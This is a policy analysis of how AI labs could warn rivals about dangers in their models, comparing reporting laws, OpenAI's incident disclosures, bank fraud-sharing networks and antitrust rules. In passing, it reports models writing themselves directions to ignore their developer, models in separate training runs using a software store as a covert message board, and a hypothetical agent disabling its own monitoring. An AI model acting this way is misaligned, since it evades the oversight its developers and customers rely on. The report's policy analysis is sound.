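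None of the rules in the table requires a company to report a danger in a competitor's model. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour duty, for instance, applies to incidents involving "a frontier model of such developer". But the bill would also open a confidential channel to any "frontier developer or member of the public", and it doesn't limit developers to reporting on their own models. As worded, the bill would require the official in charge to review every report from a frontier developer, such as Lab A, but would let the official choose whether to review one from the public, including independent researchers like Barton-Cooper.

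California's channel is also open to the public. In the EU, a company that builds a product on another company's model can file a formal complaint with the AI Office if it thinks the model's maker has broken the rules. The company complaining could be a competitor, since AI companies often build on each other's models.

Lawmakers could go further and require labs to report dangers they find in each other's models. Lab A's lawyers would then have less to argue about, and Lab B could hardly accuse Lab A of malice for obeying the law. But labs would probably protect themselves by reporting every minor finding, or avoid the duty by not testing competitors' models. Less testing would be worse than having no duty, because so many of these dangers are found only when a rival looks. The problem would be much smaller if the duty covered only imminent threats to life.

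### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents of misbehaviour by its models and announced a procedure for future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee can flag a case, which safety staff then place on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days (at least eight calendar days) and those that need a minor investigation within 12 (at least 16 calendar days). Even the shorter deadline is more than twice as long as 72 hours.

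However, OpenAI's threshold for disclosure is much lower than the legal ones. In one of the six incidents, an unreleased model wrote instructions into its own working summaries, including directions to ignore its developer's messages. In another, models in supposedly separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board. Nobody was hurt, and it isn't obvious that either case would meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. But other labs would want to know about this behaviour so they could look for it in their own models.

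The weakness is that OpenAI decides when a case is ready. The oldest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, about 11 months before the announcement. Complex cases involving third parties will generally go on the slowest track, for which Fried and Sabin give no fixed time limit. A case like the Hugging Face attack would presumably go on that track. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard, and hoped the policy would inform regulation.

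### A private warning could start the clock

A reporting duty could make private warnings between labs more effective even if the lab sending the warning never contacts the government. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident with one of its models, starting when it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that the incident has occurred. A competitor's logs might well contain such facts. The lab receiving them could still dispute them, but if it ignored a well-documented warning, it would risk a penalty of up to $1 million for each day it failed to report. Neither the FMF's published terms nor a 45-day disclosure deadline puts that kind of pressure on a company in the first few days.

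This is also what the FMF fears, and labs might refuse cross-testing as well as stay out of sharing forums. A lab might even prefer that its staff not read a competitor's messages too carefully. Congress could close that loophole by counting a warning as received once it reaches one of the developer's registered contacts. Congress would then have to let other frontier labs see the contact details.

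### The planned AI-ISAC

Reports to a regulator mostly go one way, but a government also has information that labs need. Its intelligence agencies may know, for example, that a foreign group is trying to tamper with a lab's training data. Other industries exchange such information through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), and the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, together with the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

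As Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, the plan is designed for critical infrastructure sectors that use AI, such as power or banking, and not for the companies that develop frontier models. This is a serious gap if the aim is for labs to warn each other. Banerjee and Aarne would add OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the large data centre operators, and four national security agencies, including the NSA and the FBI. The agencies would identify attackers, share unpublished software flaws and send real-time alerts. The companies would contribute incident reports, descriptions of new attack methods and early signs of coordinated campaigns.

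Their centre would handle attacks specific to machine learning as well as ordinary hacking. Existing legal protections may not cover an exchange about poisoned training data, so they want an explicit safe harbour, a rule that shields defined conduct from liability. Their proposal is mainly about attacks on developers, and it fits a tampered model better than one that misbehaves because of how its maker trained it. But they count misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, so the centre might also handle a warning like Lab A's.

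It is unclear how much of the AI-ISAC exists. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted for their 2026 paper still gave high priority to the need to "build dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports among labs, industry and government. They would probably not have done so if a working centre already served the labs.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies adopted a declaration in Paris. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), they acknowledge that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks of advanced AI alone. Their third commitment is on information sharing, reporting and early warning. According to the full text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), it covers timely information on serious cyber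 and "AI control" incidents and other early signals of serious harm, and explicitly includes sharing "between AI companies".

That wording suits a warning about a rival's model unusually well, because it covers danger signs that appear before any harm. But it creates almost no obligation. The signatories "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They set no deadline, name no one to receive a warning and provide no penalty for keeping quiet. A company could sign the declaration, learn of a danger in a competitor's model and stay silent without clearly breaking its word. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

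Accounts of who signed also differ. The Dutch government lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc counted six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more reliable because it comes from a signatory and appears with the text itself, though it gives no reason for Sakana's absence.

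Despite the disagreement, neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, which are the most important absences. Amazon is also missing from both, so only half of the FMF's six members signed. Hugging Face did sign, so it and OpenAI now have at least a shared statement of intent, which they lacked in July.

### Penalties, leaks and borders

Companies fear that what they tell a government hub will lead to penalties, and the FRONTIER Act gives them some reason to. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules. They could not collect penalties under those rules merely because an incident had happened, but the bill's reporting section would not stop them from using a report as a lead for a case under another law.

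Aviation offers a partial answer. NASA runs the reporting system for pilots and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintended violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Congress could similarly protect a lab that reports promptly and acts on a competitor's warning, but not a lab that ignores the warning. This would work best if the office that reads the warnings were separate from the one that brings cases.

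Confidentiality is harder to guarantee. An office that collected working jailbreaks from every lab would be an attractive target for spies. The bill would restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and its basic reporting form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. A report with so little detail would do little damage if it leaked, but officials couldn't use it to judge whether the danger was real. The labs could keep the dangerous details on their own systems and let cleared officials inspect them there.

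Reports may also pile up unread. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", which might cover every agent that escapes a test environment, so even a small share of the tens of thousands of incidents that Axios reported in September could overwhelm officials. The bill's registration fees would pay only for the register, and it sets no deadline for finishing the review of a report. Its reporting section also doesn't require officials to tell the maker, or other labs with the same problem, what a rival has found, so a warning could reach the government but never reach Lab B.

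Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, said incidents like the July attack shouldn't "stay behind closed doors", according to Rep. Trahan's office. But the reports would be confidential. Congress would get anonymised annual summaries, the first by January 2028, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the office receiving the reports was acting on them.

These are faults in one bill, and Congress could fix them by requiring officials to pass a credible warning to the model's maker within a day. The bill also contains a promising alternative, which would require each of the largest labs to hire a licensed, independent verification organisation and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. If that organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The organisation hired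 by Lab B would be well placed to check a competitor's warning, because it would have access to the lab and no product of its own to sell.

Governments also have interests besides safety. A report that a model can find unknown software flaws would be as useful to an intelligence agency planning an attack as to an official trying to prevent one. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 bars the government from using threat information that companies share under it to regulate their lawful activities, which is a useful precedent. But such protections depend on politics. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that political objections to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, were helping to delay a long-term renewal of the law.

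The government can easily close a hub that no law requires. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed major hacks, was created under an executive order, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. An AI-ISAC based only on an action plan would be just as easy to close.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Labs would not have to send much the same report to several states, but there would be no state system to fall back on if the federal office worked badly. The bill grew out of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call, that earlier draft's ban on state rules would have ended after three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the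 state laws.

National borders are the hardest limit. An American official can't order a Chinese lab to answer a warning, but a country can regulate foreign companies that want to sell there. American labs must already report to the EU's AI Office on models they offer in Europe, even though no US federal law requires similar reports. Governments could also agree to pass urgent warnings to each other, which is roughly what the Paris Call proposes to explore. Without the United States and China, though, such an agreement would leave out the countries where most frontier labs are.

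### Lab A's choices, and what divides the three designs

If Lab A reported the 12 shutdowns to California on Friday evening, they would probably not qualify as a critical safety incident. Nobody has been hurt, and an agent that switches off a customer's logs has not clearly deceived its developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lab A could argue that this was a loss of control, and officials would have to review its report, though not by Monday. They could not issue an emergency order, because nothing suggests an imminent catastrophe. Lab A would do better to send its logs straight to Lab B, copy in the Commerce Department, and point out that Lab B's own 72-hour reporting period might already have started. If it had, Lab B would have until Monday evening to report. But the bill isn't law, so for now Lab A can only ask Lab B to act.

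A choice between the private channel, the coordinator and the government hub depends largely on three disputed points:

- Whether rivals share when the law protects them. If they do, a private channel with good legal protection may be enough, and compulsion could do more harm than good. If they don't, someone will have to set deadlines or impose duties.
- What antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other. A private channel needs the most legal room, which a separate bill in Congress would provide, while a coordinator or an official in the middle may need less.
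- Whether a competitor's warning is true. A government that acts on a false or exaggerated one can take a safe product off the market, and a coordinator can ruin a launch by publishing it. A private channel does less damage if the warning is wrong, but it also gives the receiving lab an easy excuse to dismiss one that is right.

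## What bank fraud-sharing networks show about sharing between rivals

The same criminals steal from rival banks. A fraudster may trick a customer of one bank and collect the money through an account at another, so neither bank sees the whole scheme. Several countries let rival banks tell each other what they suspect, and the main American law allowing this dates from 2001. These networks are the best available evidence on whether competitors share information once the law protects them, and on who is harmed when a suspicion is wrong.

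### How section 314(b) works

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001. Section 314(b) of the Act protects financial firms from lawsuits when they share suspicions about money laundering or terrorism. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) runs the programme. The regulation, eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, sets out these steps:

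1. The firm registers with FinCEN. Only firms that must run an anti-money-laundering programme can join, along with associations made up entirely of such firms. Registration lasts one year.
2. Before sharing anything, the firm checks that the other firm has registered too, either on FinCEN's list or by asking.
3. The firm shares information to identify suspected laundering or terrorist activity and, where appropriate, to report it. It needs a suspicion, not proof.
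4. The recipient may use the information to identify and report such crimes, to decide whether to keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to comply with the anti-laundering rules. It may not use it for anything else, such as marketing.
5. Each firm keeps adequate procedures for protecting the information.

A firm that follows these rules has a safe harbour from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the person concerned. It loses that protection if it lets its registration lapse, skips the check, uses the information for another purpose or guards it poorly.

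If an exchange under Section 314(b) gives a bank reason to suspect a crime, the bank must still report it to the government by filing a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. It can't show the report to the other bank, or even reveal that one exists, unless the two are filing it jointly.

For years banks were unsure whether the safe harbour covered ordinary fraud. In June 2026 FinCEN said in a fact sheet that it does, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). Banks may share information in real time and in any format, including video footage and a suspect's internet addresses. They may also warn a bank that has no known connection with the suspect. The OCC, a federal bank regulator, repeated that last point to its banks in *FinCEN Guidance on Voluntary Information Sharing* (2026).

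The fact sheet is only FinCEN's reading of the law. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at the OCC, pointed out that no court has tested the safe harbour and that a customer can always sue over a disclosure. The lack of a ruling after nearly 25 years suggests that the risk is small, but it also means that a cautious legal department can rely only on guidance, which a later administration could rewrite.

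### How much banks use it

FinCEN counts the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that mention section 314(b). The figures below come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) and *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The last column shows the share of all SARs that mention section 314(b).

| Fiscal year | Registered firms | Firms mentioning 314(b) | SARs mentioning 314(b) | Share of all SARs |
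| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 7,790 | 1,300 | 26,400 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 | 1.0% |
| 2025 | 7,200 | 1,690 | 65,480 | 1.4% |

In 2025, fewer than a quarter of the registered firms mentioned the programme in even one report. These figures understate its use, because firms don't have to mention it and may file no report when a conversation clears a customer. Counting firms can also mislead, since the ten largest filers sent in about 45% of all SARs in 2024. Still, in *Beyond AML*, Sidley, a law firm that advises banks, calls the programme "often underutilized".

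The number of reports mentioning 314(b) rose about two and a half times in two years. The safe harbour alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, because it was already more than 20 years old, and the new guidance on fraud came after the period in the table. Between 2024 and 2025 the number of firms hardly changed, but the average number of these reports per firm rose from about 28 to about 39. So firms that were already sharing seem to have shared more, or to have recorded it more often.

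Earlier figures also give little support to the idea that clearer law brings in more firms. FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* counted over 7,000 participating firms at the end of 2019, about the same as in 2025. The number of firms mentioning 314(b) in their reports rose from 1,033 in 2018 to 1,523 in 2020, according to FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* for 2020. FinCEN issued new guidance in December 2020, yet the count for fiscal 2023 was lower, at 1,300. FinCEN may have changed how it counts, so the drop doesn't show that the guidance failed, but it does suggest that legal doubt wasn't the only thing holding firms back.

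Berkovic, in *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, suggests other causes. Small firms have little time for a voluntary programme. Firms don't have to answer requests, and those whose requests go unanswered stop asking. Examiners have also been reluctant to criticise a firm for staying out, but they can criticise one that joins and makes a mistake. Berkovic's company sells software to automate this work, so he has a reason to stress the practical problems. His point about resources does fit an estimate he cites, that over 40% of banks, credit unions and broker-dealers take part, against about 2% of money services businesses such as currency exchanges.

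Firms mostly blame the law for poor information sharing. In briefings for *Fighting Back* (2026), a report by Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee, many companies said this was the biggest obstacle to their work against fraud. A telecoms company recalled regulators fining firms for sharing information, and said that many companies won't share unless a law explicitly allows it. Another participant had spent more than six months negotiating a single privacy agreement. The companies would benefit from more legal protection, so they have a reason to emphasise legal risk. *Fighting Back* also lists "competitive instincts" among the causes, which a legal safe harbour doesn't remove.

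A legal safe harbour probably matters most where sharing would otherwise be unlawful or plainly risky. A bank that discusses a customer with a competitor may breach its duty to protect that customer's privacy, and section 314(b) removes much of that legal risk. Lab A wants to tell Lab B about Lab B's own product, so it has no comparable duty of secrecy as long as it removes any customer data from the logs. Its main legal worries are antitrust law and Lab B's terms of service. A safe harbour could settle those, but it would allow less new sharing than section 314(b) did.

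### FS-ISAC and the traffic-light labels

Banks also warn each other about cyberattacks, mostly through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), a non-profit that the industry set up in 1999. Several thousand financial firms in many countries pay to belong. A member that finds new malicious software, for example, can send the details to FS-ISAC, which passes them on to the others. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects much of this exchange.

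FS-ISAC members can submit information anonymously, so a bank can describe how hackers got into its systems without telling its rivals or customers that it was the victim. FS-ISAC knows that the report comes from a member, so recipients have some reason to trust it.

The sender also attaches a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use around the world:

| Label | Who may see the information |
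| --- | --- |
| Red | Only the individual people who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need to know |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force of their own, but a member that ignores them risks losing the other members' trust and perhaps its access. The labels speed up sharing because two firms that already use the protocol don't need to negotiate a confidentiality agreement before sending an urgent message.

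AI labs could adopt the labels immediately. Lab A could mark its full logs Red and send them to two named people at Lab B. Lab A could then send Labs C and D a short Amber+Strict description that doesn't name Lab B, so they could check their own agents.

Anonymity would work less well for AI labs than for banks. An unnamed sender is hard to identify among several thousand banks, but in a group of six labs, the recipient has only five possible senders to consider. Lab B could also try to identify the sender by searching its own records for the customer account that ran the 200 tasks. To stay anonymous, Lab A would have to leave out the details that make its warning convincing, or ask a neutral body to check them and vouch for the result.

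### Singapore's COSMIC

Singapore has built a stricter system than section 314(b). On 1 April 2024 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched the COSMIC platform with six large commercial banks. It covers three risks: criminals hiding behind companies, abuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*. A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows objectively defined warning signs, according to IBS Intelligence's *MAS unveils COSMIC to tackle money laundering and terrorism financing*.

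The banks send three kinds of message, and the more serious kinds require stronger warning signs. A bank that sees some warning signs about a customer can send a Request, which asks another bank what it knows. If the signs are stronger, it can send a Provide message, which shares information without being asked. In the most serious cases it can place an Alert, which puts the customer on a watchlist that all the participating banks check.

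Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information* describes the original proposal, which would have required a bank to state its reasons with every message. Banks would also have had to answer requests within a reasonable time, whereas section 314(b) does not require them to answer at all. The platform would automatically report large suspicious networks to MAS.

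The reported results so far are positive but include no numbers. Fintech News Singapore reports that information from COSMIC has led banks to file additional suspicious transaction reports and close "a significant number" of suspicious accounts. It has also helped banks and MAS find criminal networks. The Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets anti-laundering standards, recommended expanding the platform in its 2026 evaluation of Singapore, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*. MAS plans to add more banks and more kinds of risk within two years.

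However, some of the closed accounts may have belonged to innocent people. MAS itself wants to avoid "undue de-risking", which happens when banks drop legitimate customers to be safe. Outsiders can't tell how accurate the shared suspicions were without knowing how many of the customers were innocent.

COSMIC is the closest of these networks to the Frontier Model Forum, because both are small groups of large competitors. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023* notes that sharing was voluntary in the first phase, and the banks used the platform anyway. But they had helped design it, and their regulator ran it. Even so, officials said a month after the launch that the banks needed to build confidence in each other's handling of the information (Publicnow, 2024).

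### Cifas and the cost of a mistake

Under section 314(b), the customer is harmed most by an error. A bank can close a customer's account because a competitor shared a mistaken suspicion. Neither bank has to tell the customer that this was the reason, and a customer who doesn't know about the shared information can hardly correct it.

Cifas, a British non-profit whose members include banks, insurers and phone companies, runs the National Fraud Database. When a member concludes that someone has committed fraud, it can record a marker against that person's name, which other members see when the person applies to them. The marker can stay for six years, and people with one may struggle to open a bank account or get a mortgage.

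Cifas therefore requires the member to have reasonable grounds, not just a suspicion, for believing that the person committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime. The evidence must be clear, relevant and rigorous, and strong enough that the member could confidently report the matter to the police. But the member doesn't need a conviction, or even a police investigation.

Someone who suspects there is a marker against them can ask Cifas for a copy of their record and complain to the firm that filed the marker. If the firm won't remove it, they can ask Cifas for a review. They can also take a complaint about a bank to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free and can order the bank to have the marker removed.

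Many of the ombudsman's published decisions concern people who received stolen money in their accounts. The bank has to show that the money came from fraud and that the customer knew or suspected it. The customer's knowledge is often harder to prove, because criminals trick people into passing money on. Banks have lost cases when they relied on another bank's report that a payment was fraudulent and never properly asked their own customer about it. They tend to win when the customer's story keeps changing or the documents contradict it. A customer who wins may also get compensation, often a few hundred pounds, which is little for someone who has spent months without a normal bank account.

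These decisions can't show how often markers are wrong, because they cover only people who discovered a marker and persisted with a complaint. They do show how a mistake spreads. One bank reports a payment, a second records a marker because of the report, and every other member then sees what looks like an established fact. Labs could make the same mistake if Labs C and D passed on Lab A's finding without running any tests. Lab B would then seem to face three warnings, all based on the same 200 tasks.

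### Why labs have weaker reasons to share

When one bank tells another about a suspicious customer, they share an interest in acting, because the accused is a third party and both banks may lose money if they do nothing. If Lab A warned Lab B about a danger in Lab B's model, it would be warning the accused. To act on a competitor's warning, Lab B would have to admit a fault, spend money on fixing it and perhaps delay a product.

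Lab A may also profit from staying silent. Suppose it estimates the legal risk of sending a warning at $1 million, and expects to win $20 million of business if Lab B's agent fails in public. A perfect safe harbour would remove the $1 million risk, but Lab A would still have a $20 million reason not to send the warning. Banks rarely face this choice, because a fraudster who succeeds at one bank will often try the next.

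The difference is smaller when a danger threatens the whole industry. A serious accident at Lab B could bring new restrictions on every lab, and Lab A's own agent may have the same fault. Lab A may also have a stake in its rival's success, as Amazon did in Anthropic's. The engineers who find the problem may also care about preventing harm, which is probably why some warnings go out despite the commercial incentives. But warnings shouldn't depend on unusually public-spirited staff. Even banks, whose interests are better aligned than the labs', have made only modest use of their protection.

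Labs have an advantage over banks because there are few of them, people at different labs know each other, and the maker of a faulty model is usually easier to identify than the next bank in a laundering scheme. COSMIC's six banks are therefore a better guide for labs than the 7,200 firms registered with FinCEN, though COSMIC is young and has published little about its results.

### Rules that labs could borrow

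Registration would be easy to adapt for AI labs. Each lab would name people who can receive a warning at any hour, and a sender could confirm that those people were entitled to see it. But a lab that forgets its annual renewal shouldn't lose its legal protection during an emergency. FinCEN's count of registered firms fell by more than a fifth between 2023 and 2024, and Berkovic suspects that some firms had failed to renew.

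Limits on how recipients use the information would also suit AI labs, and the Frontier Model Forum already has a list of permitted uses. Section 314(b) adds a useful penalty, which is that a bank loses its safe harbour if it misuses what it learns. The same condition could apply to a lab that used a competitor's warning in its advertising.

COSMIC's rising thresholds may be the most useful feature to copy, because they would let a lab speak early without overstating what it knows. On Friday evening Lab A has 12 shutdowns in 200 tasks and hasn't ruled out a fault in its own setup. That would justify a Request asking whether Lab B has seen the same behaviour. If Lab A got the same result with a different setup, it could Provide its full evidence and ask for a fix. It would need still stronger evidence, or signs of immediate harm, to send an Alert to other labs or officials.

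Lab B should find it easier to correct a mistaken warning than a bank customer would, because it would see the accusation and has the experts to answer it. Correction gets harder once the warning has gone to others, so Lab A should have to send any correction, together with Lab B's reply, to everyone who received the original. Each warning should also name the version of the model that Lab A tested. Otherwise it could count against Lab B's later products for years, as a Cifas marker counts against a person.

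A warning scheme for labs would need a deadline for answering, which section 314(b) doesn't set for banks. A bank that gets no answer about a suspicious customer can still refuse the payment or close the account itself. If Lab B doesn't answer a warning about its agent, Lab A can stop using the agent but can't protect Lab B's other customers.

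## What antitrust law lets competitors tell each other

One of Lab A's main legal worries is antitrust law, which stops competitors from cooperating in ways that hurt their customers. US law probably allows most of what Lab A needs to tell Lab B. The risk rises sharply if the labs move from discussing a model's problems to discussing when it will go on sale.

### What section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement. A court can infer an unwritten one from how the companies behaved, but the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour alone isn't enough. If Lab B reads a warning from Lab A and decides on its own to withdraw its agent, the two labs have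 made no agreement, however much Lab A gains.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts judge agreements in two main ways. They condemn some outright, or "per se", typically agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output. In these cases, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, and the defendants can't plead good intentions. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Rule-of-reason cases are slow and expensive, but defendants win most of them.

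A company's lawyers therefore care which test a court would use. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst agreements as crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times its losses, so a customer who lost $10 million because two labs agreed to hold back a product could recover $30 million plus legal fees. Federal officials can promise not to sue, but states and private parties still could.

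### When exchanging information is illegal

In *Maple Flooring* (1925), the Supreme Court found nothing illegal in an association of flooring makers circulating average costs and details of past sales without naming the customers. In *Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a particular customer. The Court ruled against them because the exchange tended to stop prices from falling, even though they had not agreed to charge any particular price.

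The Supreme Court set out the modern approach in *United States Gypsum* (1978), a case about plasterboard makers who checked prices with each other. It said that exchanging information, even about prices, isn't automatically illegal and can make a market more efficient. Whether an exchange is legal depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

The first factor counts against frontier labs, because there are few enough of them that each can easily follow what the others do. The second usually helps them, since a description of a jailbreak doesn't help a rival set prices. But some safety information is also commercial information. A rival can use test results for an unreleased model to judge how strong the model will be and roughly when it will come out. Felstead gives projected release dates and pricing plans as examples of details that could weaken competition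 if shared, even without any agreement between the labs.

### Why safety is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients couldn't compare bids. The society argued that price competition would push engineers to cut corners and make buildings dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the prediction was right. The Court reasoned that Congress had already chosen competition, and that this choice "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". It added that so many products can cause serious harm that an exception for dangerous ones would practically repeal the Sherman Act.

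Labs that agreed to slow down because racing makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument as the engineers. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably bars officials and courts from ever letting safety benefits make up for lost competition.

Safety can still matter under the decision. A defendant can argue that cooperation made a product better, because better products are one of the things competition is supposed to deliver. Lab A's warning helps Lab B sell a safer agent without requiring anyone to sell less. A joint delay is much harder to defend this way, because its benefit comes from competing less.

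Courts also have reason to be suspicious of competitors who cooperate for the public good. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) cites a 1969 case in which the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint programme on smog to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether the accusation was true. Hovenkamp, an antitrust scholar, thinks a bare agreement to restrain innovation in AI is unlikely to work. He expects that profit-maximising companies would choose the pace that suited them, which would be much slower than the pace that suited everyone else.

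He is more hopeful about safety standards. Courts judge genuine standard-setting under the rule of reason and usually defer to the experts, within limits. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring organised votes against plastic conduit, regardless of its merits, at a fire-safety association. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove a rival's boiler-safety device, and the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An association of labs that passed on a false warning about a member's rival could face a similar claim. This is a good reason for a neutral party, rather than the competitors, to rate how serious a warning is.

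### Which parts of a warning are risky

The table ranks the things Lab A might do. The ranking applies general antitrust principles, not a ruling about AI labs.

| What Lab A does | Legal risk | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describes the flaw in Lab B's agent | Low | Reveals nothing about either company's prices or plans |
| Sends its logs and test results | Low | Concerns a product already on sale, provided that Lab A removes customer data and commercial details |
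| Reveals what its own unreleased model can do, or when it will launch | Medium to high | Lets Lab B adjust its own plans, even without an agreement |
| Asks Lab B to delay or withdraw its agent | Medium to high | A request is not an agreement, but a court could infer one from what happens next |
| Agrees with Lab B that both will delay | Very high | Courts usually condemn agreements to restrict output outright |

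Suppose Lab A writes to Lab B on Friday evening that Lab B's agent switched off its own monitoring in 12 of 200 tasks. Lab A attaches the logs and offers to help rerun the test. On Saturday, Lab B calls back and asks whether Lab A's own agent does the same. Lab A can safely answer for the version it already sells. But if it adds that its next model has the same fault and therefore won't launch before March, it has told a competitor its launch plans.

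On Sunday an executive at Lab B offers to withdraw its agent if Lab A withdraws its own, so that neither loses customers to the other. Accepting might well be safest for the public, since both agents may be faulty, but it would also carry the most legal risk, because two competitors would be trading promises about what they sell. Lab A should reply that each company will decide for itself, and keep a record of that reply.

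The request in the fourth row is harder to judge. The FTC has treated even an unsuccessful invitation to collude as an unfair method of competition, under a different statute. Urging a company to fix a dangerous product is very different from proposing a cartel, but Lab A would profit from Lab B's absence, and a plaintiff would point that out. Lab A can reduce the risk by explaining how serious it thinks the danger is and leaving the remedy to Lab B, which might prefer to remove some of the agent's permissions.

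Lab A can also warn Labs C and D. If the three then agreed to stop buying Lab B's agent, they would risk a claim that they had organised a boycott.

Felstead assesses four ways for labs to pause development after a dangerous finding, all proposed by Alaga and Schuett in 2023. If each lab pauses voluntarily, with no understanding between them, the antitrust risk is small. If the labs sign a contract to pause together, the risk is considerable. They could instead each hire the same outside auditor and promise to pause whenever it reports that any lab's model has failed. One company's test result could still stop another's work, but a court might apply the rule of reason because the auditor is independent and uses fixed criteria. Labs that pause because a law requires it don't violate antitrust law. The same holds for warnings, so a government could order Labs A and B to restrict their agents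 even where the two companies couldn't safely agree to do so themselves.

### The 2014 statement and the 2015 Act

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC addressed the same worry in cybersecurity. They noted that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their advisers had warned them about antitrust, but said they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock", as quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

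That statement still stands, but it only partly covers AI. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank that wants a safe harbour for AI safety work, points out that the statement deals with technical details such as the signatures of known attacks and the internet addresses they come from. A jailbreak is less like these details, and a model's habit of deceiving its operator is even less like them. The statement also gives only the views of two federal agencies, so it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

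Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies don't violate antitrust law by giving each other a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure", or by helping each other prevent, investigate or reduce a cybersecurity threat, as long as they do so for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption doesn't cover price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges about prices, customer lists or future competitive planning, so it wouldn't protect a lab that revealed a launch date.

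Lawyers can reasonably disagree about how much of AI safety this covers. The Act counts a method of defeating a security control as a threat indicator, which describes many jailbreaks fairly well. An agent that switches off its customer's logs also looks like a security problem. But a model that gives good advice on making a biological weapon can be dangerous without threatening any computer system. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence. He said he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs, but he would still like Congress to update them, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Just Security's article takes the stricter view that the Act does not cover the current set of risks.

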